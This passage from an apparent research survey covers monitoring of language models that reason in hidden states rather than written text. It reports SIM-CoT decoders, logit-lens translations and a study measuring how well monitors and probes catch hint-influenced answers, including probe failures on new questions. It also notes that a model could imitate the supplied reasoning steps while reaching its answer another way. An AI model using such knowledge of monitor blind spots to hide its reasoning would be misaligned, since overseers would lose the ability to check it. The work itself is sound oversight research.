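The weakness of this approach for oversight is that training rewards the model when its states match the steps of a solution that people supplied. A model could learn to produce those steps while getting its answer another way, and only a causal intervention would reveal this. The method also needs reference solutions, which may not exist for the kinds of reasoning overseers most want to detect.

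### Translating hidden states into text

*SIM-CoT* (2025) trains a second language model to turn each hidden reasoning state into the whole corresponding written step, instead of reading one word at each position. The original method isn't looped in the sense used here, because it feeds the final hidden state back in as the next input token.

Fan and colleagues built a looped version and trained the decoder to write the first step from the first block after one loop, the second step from the second block after two, and so on. With the 3-billion-weight model, it scored 69.9 percent on GSM8K, about the same as LOTUS. Smaller models lost more accuracy. A version based on GPT-2 scored 35.5 percent, compared with 44.1 for LOTUS and 42.7 for written reasoning.

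The translations were also less accurate than they first appeared. The decoder predicted 84.3 percent of reference tokens correctly when given the correct earlier tokens, but only 64.5 percent when it had to continue from its own output, as it would in real use. Reading LOTUS directly with the unembedding did better.

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether translations help a monitor catch a specific behaviour. They studied *SIM-CoT* and CODI, a related method that also reasons in hidden states but doesn't train each state to match a step. Neither model was looped. They added the correct answer to the prompt as the user's guess, and the monitor had to detect when this hint had changed the model's answer. To get enough examples of this, they first fine-tuned the models to rely on such hints.

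They compared a probe on the hidden states at the answer with language models fine-tuned to read text. The AUROC averages below are calculated from the scores and changes they report.

| Task and model | Text the model wrote | Logit-lens translation | Decoder translation | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, written reasoning | 0.92 | – | – | 0.91 |
| Maths, CODI | 0.81 | 0.89 | – | 0.90 |
| Maths, *SIM-CoT* | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
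| Common-sense questions, written reasoning | 0.68 | – | – | 0.81 |
| Common-sense questions, CODI | 0.78 | 0.77 | – | 0.91 |
| Common-sense questions, *SIM-CoT* | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

On maths questions, logit lens translations recovered most of what the monitor lost when the model stopped writing its reasoning. These translations were often noisy but included numbers from the calculation. The purpose-built decoder helped less. On common-sense questions, neither kind of translation helped much, and the decoder kept producing uninformative phrases that began with "People".

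Written reasoning was useful in maths because it often contradicted an answer that a hint had changed. In those cases, the last calculated result differed from the answer 79 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent otherwise. On common-sense questions, a model could more easily write a plausible argument for the hinted answer. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to hidden states mattered more than whether the model wrote its reasoning down.

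The probe did well in most of these tests, but it did not always transfer to new questions. On a different set of common-sense questions, its AUROC for *SIM-CoT* fell from 0.78 to 0.53, close to chance. For the model with written reasoning, it fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. In maths, the probe's AUROC fell by at most 0.05 on new problems for any of these models.
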